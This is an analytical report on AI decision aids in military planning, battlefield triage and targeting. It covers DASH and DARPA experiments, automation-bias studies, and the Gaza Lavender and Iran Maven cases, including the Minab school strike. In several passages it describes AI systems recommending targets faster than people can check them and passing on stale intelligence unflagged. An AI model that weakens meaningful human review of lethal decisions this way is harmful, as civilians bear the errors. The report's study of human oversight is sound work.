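In Ohlund's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If software got each step right 97% of the time and nobody caught its mistakes, only about 67% of plans (0.97¹³) would have no errors. The same arithmetic applies to people, who would have to do much better than they did in DASH 3 to reach 67%.

In May 2026, the Air Force combined three of these steps in an experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces needed. Different companies built the tools, which exchanged data through software from the Air Force's research laboratory.

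Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but could do five or six in that time with the software. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) also reports that the number and quality of plans rose sharply in the second week. This was not an independent test, because the operators who assessed the tools were working with the developers, who sat directly behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*) that data analysis was still under way, though early trends on speed were similar to those in the earlier experiments.

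Another DASH experiment, in July 2026, went further towards testing choices that are hard to settle in advance. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) reports that teams again built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, but the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and gave people ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Henley gives no performance figures, so it's unclear how well the software coped. Changing the rules is a useful test because a tool that keeps applying the old ones could quickly and consistently recommend the wrong actions.

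### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some military decisions have no single right answer, unlike the question of whether a plan to bomb a bridge allows for enough fuel. Two experienced medics may treat the same casualties in a different order without either being mistaken, and DARPA (2022) noted that two seasoned commanders can also differ over tactics when the options are difficult. In 2022 DARPA began a programme called In the Moment to find out whether machines could make decisions of this kind. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as building algorithms for battlefield triage that share important attributes of people whom others trust, along with a score for how closely they match. DARPA (2024) describes the goal as algorithms that people trust to make such decisions independently.

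*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and someone who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. A language model with no special instructions treats the thief first, but when researchers set it to give high priority to "moral desert", it treats the other person first. As with the ship's crew and the two sets of costs, the decision is reversed even though the facts are the same.

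Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested how reliably language models follow such settings. They used 62 triage scenarios with several plausible options each. The scenarios covered six attributes:

- following protocol even when there is reason to make an exception
- treating people equally whatever their identity or past actions
- avoiding risk
- continuing with the current patient
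- favouring patients who deserve it more
- doing the most good for the group

To get a decision that gave high priority to equal treatment, for example, the researchers collected five answers from the model with instructions describing that attitude and five with instructions describing low priority. Each answer in the first set counted for the option it chose, each answer in the second set counted against the option it chose, and the option with the highest total won.

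Without instructions, the best of the four models chose the option that matched the target about half the time. This rose to between 76% and 80% with instructions, and to between 83% and 86% with the voting method. Another model, Falcon, remained below 50% even with voting. All four were small models from 2023, so newer ones would probably match the target more reliably. These percentages measure how often a model chose the option that researchers had labelled as, for example, risk-averse, not how many patients would survive.

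Kitware, where several of these researchers work, later stopped letting the language model choose directly. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method in which the model rates each option on the relevant attributes, and a formula picks the option whose ratings are nearest to the target. If a medic's target for moral desert is 0.8, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.3 and treating the other person first at 0.9, the formula picks the other person. Anyone who objects to the choice can then check whether the fault lies in the ratings or the target.

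### How do researchers measure a medic's priorities?

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, gave people short triage problems, each of which forced a trade-off. Someone who usually tries to save the most lives will sometimes make an exception, so they represented each attribute as a probability distribution instead of a single score. They then compared the person's distribution with the machine's, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

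D = H(average of P and Q) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are the two distributions, and H is the average information, Σ p × log₂(1/p), which also appears in the Hick-Hyman law. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80% of cases and a machine does so in 60%, D is about 0.03. If the machine does so in 20%, D is about 0.28.

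Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 problems per person in each scenario for an accurate profile. They used far fewer and filled the gaps with statistical smoothing, so a machine that matches a medic's profile may be matching only a rough estimate.

Their tests of whether people trust machines with similar priorities had mixed results. Among 32 military and civilian medical staff, similarity didn't predict trust for either attribute they studied, which were saving the most lives and giving priority to patients likely to recover a good quality of life. After they revised the scenarios, similarity predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after they rescored the answers with a new method. Reanalysing data after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so the final result needed a fresh test.

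McVay, de Visser and colleagues found some further support in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a study of 64 US military medical staff, mostly combat medics. It covered four attributes, including how much someone favours members of their own unit and protects their own safety. Similarity again predicted trust, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.23, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

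### Would medics hand over the decision?

When participants had to choose between a machine set to match their priorities and one without such settings, they chose the matching machine 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the programme's target for its current phase, up from 60%. This phase began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber security, and aims to delegate decisions to machines with no person in the loop.

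But the participants were choosing between two machines. Someone who prefers one machine to another might still rather make the decision themselves, or leave it to a colleague. In a British trial with DARPA in October 2025, medics reviewed the decisions of an unseen "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. The medics learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory. Withholding this is a good way to separate the effect of shared priorities from general attitudes to AI, but it means the trial doesn't show whether medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine.

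Trust also doesn't establish that the machine's decisions are good. A medic who favours his own unit may trust a machine that does the same, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded troops get treatment. This leaves room for preferences only when injuries are similar. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that anyone who builds an adjustable system has to decide which settings to allow. That decision can't come from the individual medic's profile, because the profile may itself need correcting.

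### What the machines chose and what people chose for them

The Air Force and DARPA automated different parts of the choice.

| Part of the choice | DASH and MASH | In the Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Commander's guidance | The medic's earlier answers |
| Setting limits | Rules of engagement | Researchers decided which attributes and options to include |
| Supplying the facts | Mostly a briefing and data tables | Researchers' scenarios |
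| Generating options | Machine | Researchers |
| Comparing options | Machine, with people checking | Machine |
| Making the final choice | People | Machine, in simulated cases |

The DASH tools produced options for people to choose from. For the triage systems, people supplied the options and the system made the choice. Ohlund compared a battle manager to a staff officer who prepares "the highest quality menu of decisions" for a commander with the authority to act. A single tool could both produce the options and choose among them, and nothing in the results suggests that this would be technically difficult. But its errors could then reach the battlefield without anyone having looked at the options or the choice.

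The best software already seems to match or beat trained people at planning problems with clear aims and good data, and it is much faster. The evidence is weaker for problems where the commander's aims conflict or the data may be false, because these experiments either left such problems out or have not yet produced performance figures for them.

The time available also limits how much of the final choice people can keep. A commander with an hour to plan an airstrike can read several machine-written plans and reject them all, but a captain with 22 seconds has little time to compare options.

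## What happens when a machine recommends and a person must approve in little time?

When the captain has 22 seconds to stop a missile, the simplest design gives him one recommendation and a button to approve it. His approval adds safety only if he notices when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested how often people notice, mostly in simulators, and the result depends largely on whether the machine supplies information or recommends an action.

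### Information and recommendations

When a display recommends a target, the operator can approve it without looking at the data. She would have to look if the display only listed each aircraft's distance, speed and height, because she would need to work out for herself which aircraft matters most.

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared the two kinds of help in a simulated ground battle in 2007. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the experiment. With one of four aids, participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, picked the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to attack it.

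| Aid | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with distances and other facts |
| Low decision automation | Every pairing, in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The top three pairings |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing |

The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When they were right, people made more accurate choices, and the single best pairing helped most. Correct recommendations also made people faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision automation, including the full ranked list, which showed every option. It did not fall sharply with the information aid. Ranking the pairings seems to have been enough to stop people from weighing them for themselves.

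The aid's wrong recommendations did more harm when it was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman and his co-authors attribute this to over-reliance, since people who rarely see an aid fail have less reason to check it. In an earlier air-defence experiment, from 1990, bad advice did more harm when presented as a recommendation than as information about the target. In another simulated battle, the same was true whether people worked for 10 minutes or 30.

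Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that designers can automate information very heavily but should automate decisions only moderately, unless the software is perfectly reliable. That may be too strict. Suppose a person chooses correctly 85% of the time with information alone, 95% of the time when a recommendation is right, and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If r is the share of recommendations that are right, recommendations improve accuracy when:

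0.95r + 0.5(1 − r) > 0.85

This holds when r is above about 78%, so a good enough aid can raise average accuracy even though people follow many of its mistakes. These numbers are invented, and an aid that passed this test would still be unacceptable if it was usually wrong about airliners.

Information can also act much like a recommendation. In 2003, the Patriot's computer labelled a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The label only classified the object, but the crew expected to defend themselves against such missiles, so it was close to a recommendation to fire.

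### Where failures become costly

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation that runs from −1 (people always did worse with more automation) to 1 (they always did better).

| | All the experiments | Experiments that went from automating analysis to automating choice |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 0.68 |
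| Performance when it broke down and people took over | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation generally improved performance while it worked but worsened it when the automation failed. Performance suffered most when designers had moved from automating the analysis to automating the choice. A likely reason is that people who still have to choose keep up their understanding of the situation.

The −0.90 is rough because only six experiments crossed that boundary and not all of them measured breakdowns. A breakdown also leaves people with no help, whereas a wrong recommendation looks like a normal one. Most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple ones.

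A warship is complex, so their objection has some force. But imperfect automation can impair experienced staff too. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) tested professional air traffic controllers, who have to spot aircraft that will pass too close to each other. Reliable automation helped them spot these conflicts better and sooner than they did unaided, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect.

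### Out of the loop

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people recover when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice. When the program failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from working through the problem to watching a machine do it.

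*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over.

A more reliable machine can still be safer overall, even if its operator catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in 10% of cases and its operator catches 60% of them, so mistakes get through in 4% of cases. A better machine makes a mistake in 1% of cases and its less attentive operator catches only 20% of them, so mistakes get through in 0.8% of cases, a fifth as many. But the second operator prevents a mistake in only one case in 500, compared with one in 17 for the first, so a navy shouldn't rely on the operator as its main protection against the mistakes that remain.

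Driving research gives some idea of how long people need to take back control from a machine and understand the situation. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that drivers of automated cars took 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Understanding the traffic takes longer. In a 2017 laboratory experiment, 34 people watched animated traffic for between 1 and 20 seconds and then reconstructed the scene from memory. Their recall of the number and positions of the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. In a driving simulator, people took 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably again after taking over.

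A ship's operator who needed as long as those viewers to learn where everything was would use between a third and just over half of a 22-second window. She might need less time because she is already on watch, whereas an automated car's driver may be reading, or she might need more because a radar display is less familiar than a road. Drivers who use the attention freed by automation to watch the road can notice more than they would when driving manually, but those who turn to other tasks notice less.

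### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

Even an alert operator can accept bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

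People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are small, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice often made sense.

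Soldiers might follow wrong AI advice less often than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%, but these seem to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, a statistical model in the study puts the rates at about 8% and 18%.

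Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence that distrust is a much bigger problem than over-reliance. The cadets did five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 trials, close to the 516 the study counts. The study's total therefore appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer counts as having rejected correct advice.

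Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested than when it was described as untested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Training may explain this difference, but the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the matched public, and they did it in 2025, three years after the public.

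Neither survey shows how much haste contributes to automation bias, because all participants had similar time limits. They also had to give their own answer before seeing any advice. On a ship, the software's label may be the first thing an operator sees, which would make it harder for her to form an independent view.

### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

A person who resists some bad advice may still make the overall result worse by overruling good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), where g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

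The loss from pairing a person with an AI was larger when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54), but when the person was better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

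The arithmetic of disagreement shows how hard it is to improve on a better machine. Suppose a machine identifies aircraft as friendly or hostile correctly 90% of the time, a person does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- machine right, person wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases
- person right, machine wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of cases

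The machine is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or 79%. The person improves on the machine only if they settle more than 79% of these correctly. Settling them by coin toss would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%.

Newer AI hasn't removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. In the 420 papers it found, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks were small, but the result closely matches the earlier one.

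These averages aren't enough to determine who should decide whether to fire. Most of the experiments had nothing to do with war, and they compare the human-machine pair with whichever partner did better alone. A navy would have to know in advance which partner that would be, and the answer could change. If an enemy finds a way to fool the software, the person may become the better judge even if the software was better before.

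### What helps?

One remedy is to show people the evidence and have them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In a 2022 experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading of an X-ray first were less likely to agree with the AI. But this was true whether the AI was right or wrong, so the method made them more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

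Displaying the machine's confidence has a similar weakness. In the 2024 meta-analysis, it did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. It also brought no overall benefit in a simulation where people accepted or rejected advice on a series of missions. When the displayed confidence was lower, people rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice, and they took longer.

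In the same simulation, showing people more of the reasoning behind the advice made them more accurate and faster. Evidence on explanations in general is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in their 2026 analysis, people given explanations gained more from AI. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently, and that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the operator can quickly check, such as an aircraft's altitude over the past minute.

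Letting people see a machine fail during training also has some effect. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated industrial plant, 24 people used a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used this kind of training, so crews trained this way might do better than those results suggest.

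Designers can also slow approval, for example by imposing a delay or making people ask for the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures in 2021 and found that people followed wrong advice less often than when the advice came only with an explanation. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) objects that many such remedies depend on users' self-awareness. An operator who wrongly thinks she understands the situation may use the extra seconds to confirm her mistake.

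Another approach is to block the dangerous options. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one of six possible actions. This can prevent mistakes, but a person left with only one action has little real responsibility for taking it, and a person is often included so that someone is responsible.

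Dividing the work between person and machine may be more promising than having a person approve all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. Perry World House gives the military example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft. But a catapult launch is a familiar problem with an agreed aim, unlike deciding whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile.

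### When does checking use up the time saved?

All these remedies except training take time at the moment of decision, and so does any proper check. If a person needs H seconds to decide alone, the machine needs m seconds to recommend and the person needs c seconds to check, the machine saves time only when:

m + c < H

A real check is possible only if m + c also fits within the time budget.

Planning often meets both conditions, because checking a plan tends to be quicker than writing one. The DASH 2 software produced ten plans in seconds, while people needed 16 minutes to produce three. If an officer took a minute to check each of the software's plans, the whole process would take just over 10 minutes. Checking only the best few would save more time.

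Identifying an aircraft is harder to speed up this way. To check the software's answer, the operator may have to recheck the aircraft's height, route and signals, which is most of what she would have done without the software. But sometimes a single fact is enough, as the airliner's climb might have been for the *Vincennes* crew.

Making many decisions can exhaust people even when they have enough time for each one. If software recommends a target every 30 seconds and a proper check takes 10 minutes, one officer can check only one target in 20. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect officers in this position to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the AI or change its settings without permission. They argue that keeping people in control of every decision will therefore fail in intense, fast-moving wars. Their argument is a prediction about behaviour,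 and it depends on commanders being unable to slow the recommendations or add staff. In this example, twenty officers could check every target, or a commander could set the software to recommend fewer.

Extra staff won't help when a single missile is 22 seconds away, because dividing one person's check among more people won't make it fast enough. The crew can decide beforehand which facts would make them hold fire, and have the display show those facts first. If there is too little time even for that check, requiring approval delays the shot without letting the person judge whether to fire.

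## What happened when AI sped up targeting in real wars?

A captain facing a missile has seconds to decide, but the people who plan airstrikes often have days or weeks to check a target. Even with that time, they can approve the wrong one, as they did before AI was involved.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the CIA proposed bombing the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. On 7 May 1999, a US aircraft hit the coordinates the CIA had supplied. The building there was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens.

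George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. An intelligence officer had the target agency's street address but no map that showed it, so he estimated its position from the house numbers on parallel streets. The agency's real headquarters was about 300 metres from the embassy. The embassy had moved in 1996, and none of the databases the military used to check targets had its new location.

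Several people reviewed the target before the strike, but they mainly checked the coordinates against a database entry that an analyst had made from the same coordinates. The New York Times (2026) reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. One intelligence officer suspected an error and telephoned colleagues in Europe, but his doubts did not stop the attack.

China did not accept that the bombing was an accident. The British newspaper The Observer later quoted unnamed NATO officers who said it was deliberate, but the US and British governments denied this. If Tenet's account is right, awareness failed at the level of perception, because the people who approved the strike did not know the building was the Chinese embassy. They had enough time, and someone who had visited the embassy could easily have corrected them, but a faster computer working from the same databases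 would have approved the target too.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In the war that began in October 2023, Israel used software to propose far more targets than before. The Gospel proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender proposes people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) describes both as AI systems that combine intelligence and recommend targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 a day.

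The most serious allegations come from a report in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the report, the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 10% of them wrong, then allowed officers to rely on the list.

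If those figures are right and the sample was typical, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is male could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not to his brother. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same 26 days, so the shortage of time was partly due to staffing and priorities.

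The army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It had earlier said that the Gospel's recommendations should match a human analyst's own identification. The denial about Lavender is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members who resembled known ones. But he also said that people made the decisions, and the lecture doesn't show how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

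By the anonymous officers' account, the main failure was in comprehension. The software had data about a person's phone and contacts but sometimes drew the wrong conclusion about who he was. One source told the two outlets that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run interior security ministry whom he did not consider militants. A more accurate machine trained on that data would have reproduced its labels more faithfully. Officers also described bombing homes after the target had left, which is a failure to update his location or project his movements.

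Officers would probably have caught some of these mistakes if they had had more time and used it to look at other evidence. Nobody outside the army can tell how many, because Israel hasn't published how many attacks followed a Lavender recommendation, what else the officers saw, or how often they rejected a name.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military called its part Operation Epic Fury. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

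The main software was the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. Before the war it suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that it helped planners choose weapons. These functions make it a decision support system, and it automates some of the ranking that made people worse at catching errors in Rovira's experiment.

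Maven included Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude did differ. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times reported that it helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. The difference matters because an error in choosing what to put on a list is harder to see than an error in a summary, which can be checked against the document.

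Much of the public argument was about Claude. Baker (2026) objects in *Kill Chain* that this distracted people from Maven, the system the targeting ran on.

It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. Cooper said that AI tools had reduced work from hours or days to seconds, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The number of aircraft and missiles available also limits how many targets a force can hit, and the United States had spent decades preparing target lists for a war with Iran.

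A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long anyone had to approve each one. Legal advisers normally review targets before a commander, usually a three-star, approves them, a former official told the Washington Post. Albergotti reports that reviewers would also have checked them again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. Spending an extra hour on each of the first day's targets would have taken 60 analysts about two days. The intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands, but they had other work, and one person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed them.

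Faster targeting also didn't determine whether the strikes would achieve their purpose. Cooper said the campaign met its military objectives in under 40 days. But O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If Feldstein is right, the leaders failed at projection by misjudging what the strikes would achieve, which Maven wasn't built to predict.

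### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had been calling parents to come and collect their children. One father, whose sons aged 7 and 8 were both killed, told the Washington Post that he was waiting outside for them when the first missile hit.

A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead in the Minab strike, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian officials have said at least 175 people died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles.

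President Trump at first blamed Iran. A preliminary US military inquiry found within two weeks that the United States was responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times. The government still hadn't formally accepted responsibility when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack four months later, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

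The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The dates below come from satellite images and, for 2019, from a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the military's review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation.

| Date | The building | US intelligence |
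|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | Inside the naval base | A military site |
| 2013–2016 | A wall separates it from the base, and it gets its own entrances | Still a military site |
| 2017–2018 | Images show a play area, a football pitch and painted walls | Still a military site |
| 2019 | In use as a school | An analyst notices the changes but records them in a system with no link to the main database |
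| 28 February 2026 | Children are inside | Still a military site in the data that Central Command receives |

The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains much of this data, had sent Central Command data in which the school was labelled a military target. Officers there used the old data to produce coordinates. One of the Post's sources said the officers had approved the building as a target thinking it was a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot target in the same area.

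As in Belgrade, the first failure was in perception, because the people choosing the target did not have the current facts about it. In both cases someone had noticed a problem, but the correction did not reach the people who needed it.

The databases contained warnings that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen, quotes sources who say senior commanders bypassed those warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the commanders knew that they did not know what was there and chose to attack anyway, so their decision may not have been a failure of awareness.

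Central Command's team for preventing civilian deaths might have questioned the target, but nobody from it reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut the staff who do this work by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources.

### Did AI contribute?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had missed the school, and he argued that AI would probably not have made such an error.

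Bloomberg's later investigation gives the software a larger role. It reports that the military's records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much, and that some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Erfan's article describes over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside the old data and the staff cuts, although its title says that the Pentagon blamed AI.

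The two accounts fit together fairly well. People made the original error years before the war, and Maven seems to have passed it on. That could still have made matters worse, because a site on a new, ranked list looks recently checked. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff misunderstood what the machine was doing and so misjudged how far to trust its list.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence that Maven caused the strike. The published accounts don't establish whether Claude processed anything about the school.

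A check against an independent source would very probably have caught the error. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A person who thought to look could have found it in minutes.

Software could also have made that check. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's main databases.

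These changes support Albergotti's view that AI could prevent such errors, but only if the AI examines fresh evidence. Maven worked from the old records and repeated the mistake. Recognising objects in images would not fully solve the problem either, since Air Force Times cites 2024 figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. A new alert would also do little for commanders who were willing to ignore the old ones. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that those alerts were already built into the platform where staff developed targets.

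Speed can increase the number of mistakes in two ways. If a force attacks N targets, a share e of its list is wrong and reviewers catch a share k of the errors, then:

wrong strikes = N × e × (1 − k)

A force that speeds up targeting can make many more mistakes without its data getting any worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of a target list is wrong. If the list has 1,000 targets and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, there is one wrong strike. If the force doubles the number of targets and the rushed reviewers catch only 80%, there are four.

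Nobody can fill in the real numbers for Iran. Minab is one known error among more than 13,000 targets, and there may be others that journalists and investigators have not found. There is also no comparable campaign without Maven to measure it against. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike, but that the Pentagon had not ordered the third and most thorough stage by early July. An official told him that an independent investigation had replaced it. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

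### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The title of Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, indicates the worry that software can produce targets faster than people can confirm they are genuine.

The military says people remain in charge. Cooper said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In a Yeshiva World report the week after the hearing, Pentagon officials stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab.

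Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the witnesses' concern that someone could approve Maven's recommendations without being able to judge them. That concern doesn't depend on Maven firing a missile by itself. At Minab, a commander who saw a building labelled as a military site, on a list that staff believed Maven had checked, would have had little reason to refuse. A commander who saw the warning about old data and dismissed it would have had more control, but used it badly. The public still doesn't know who approved the school as a target or what that person saw.

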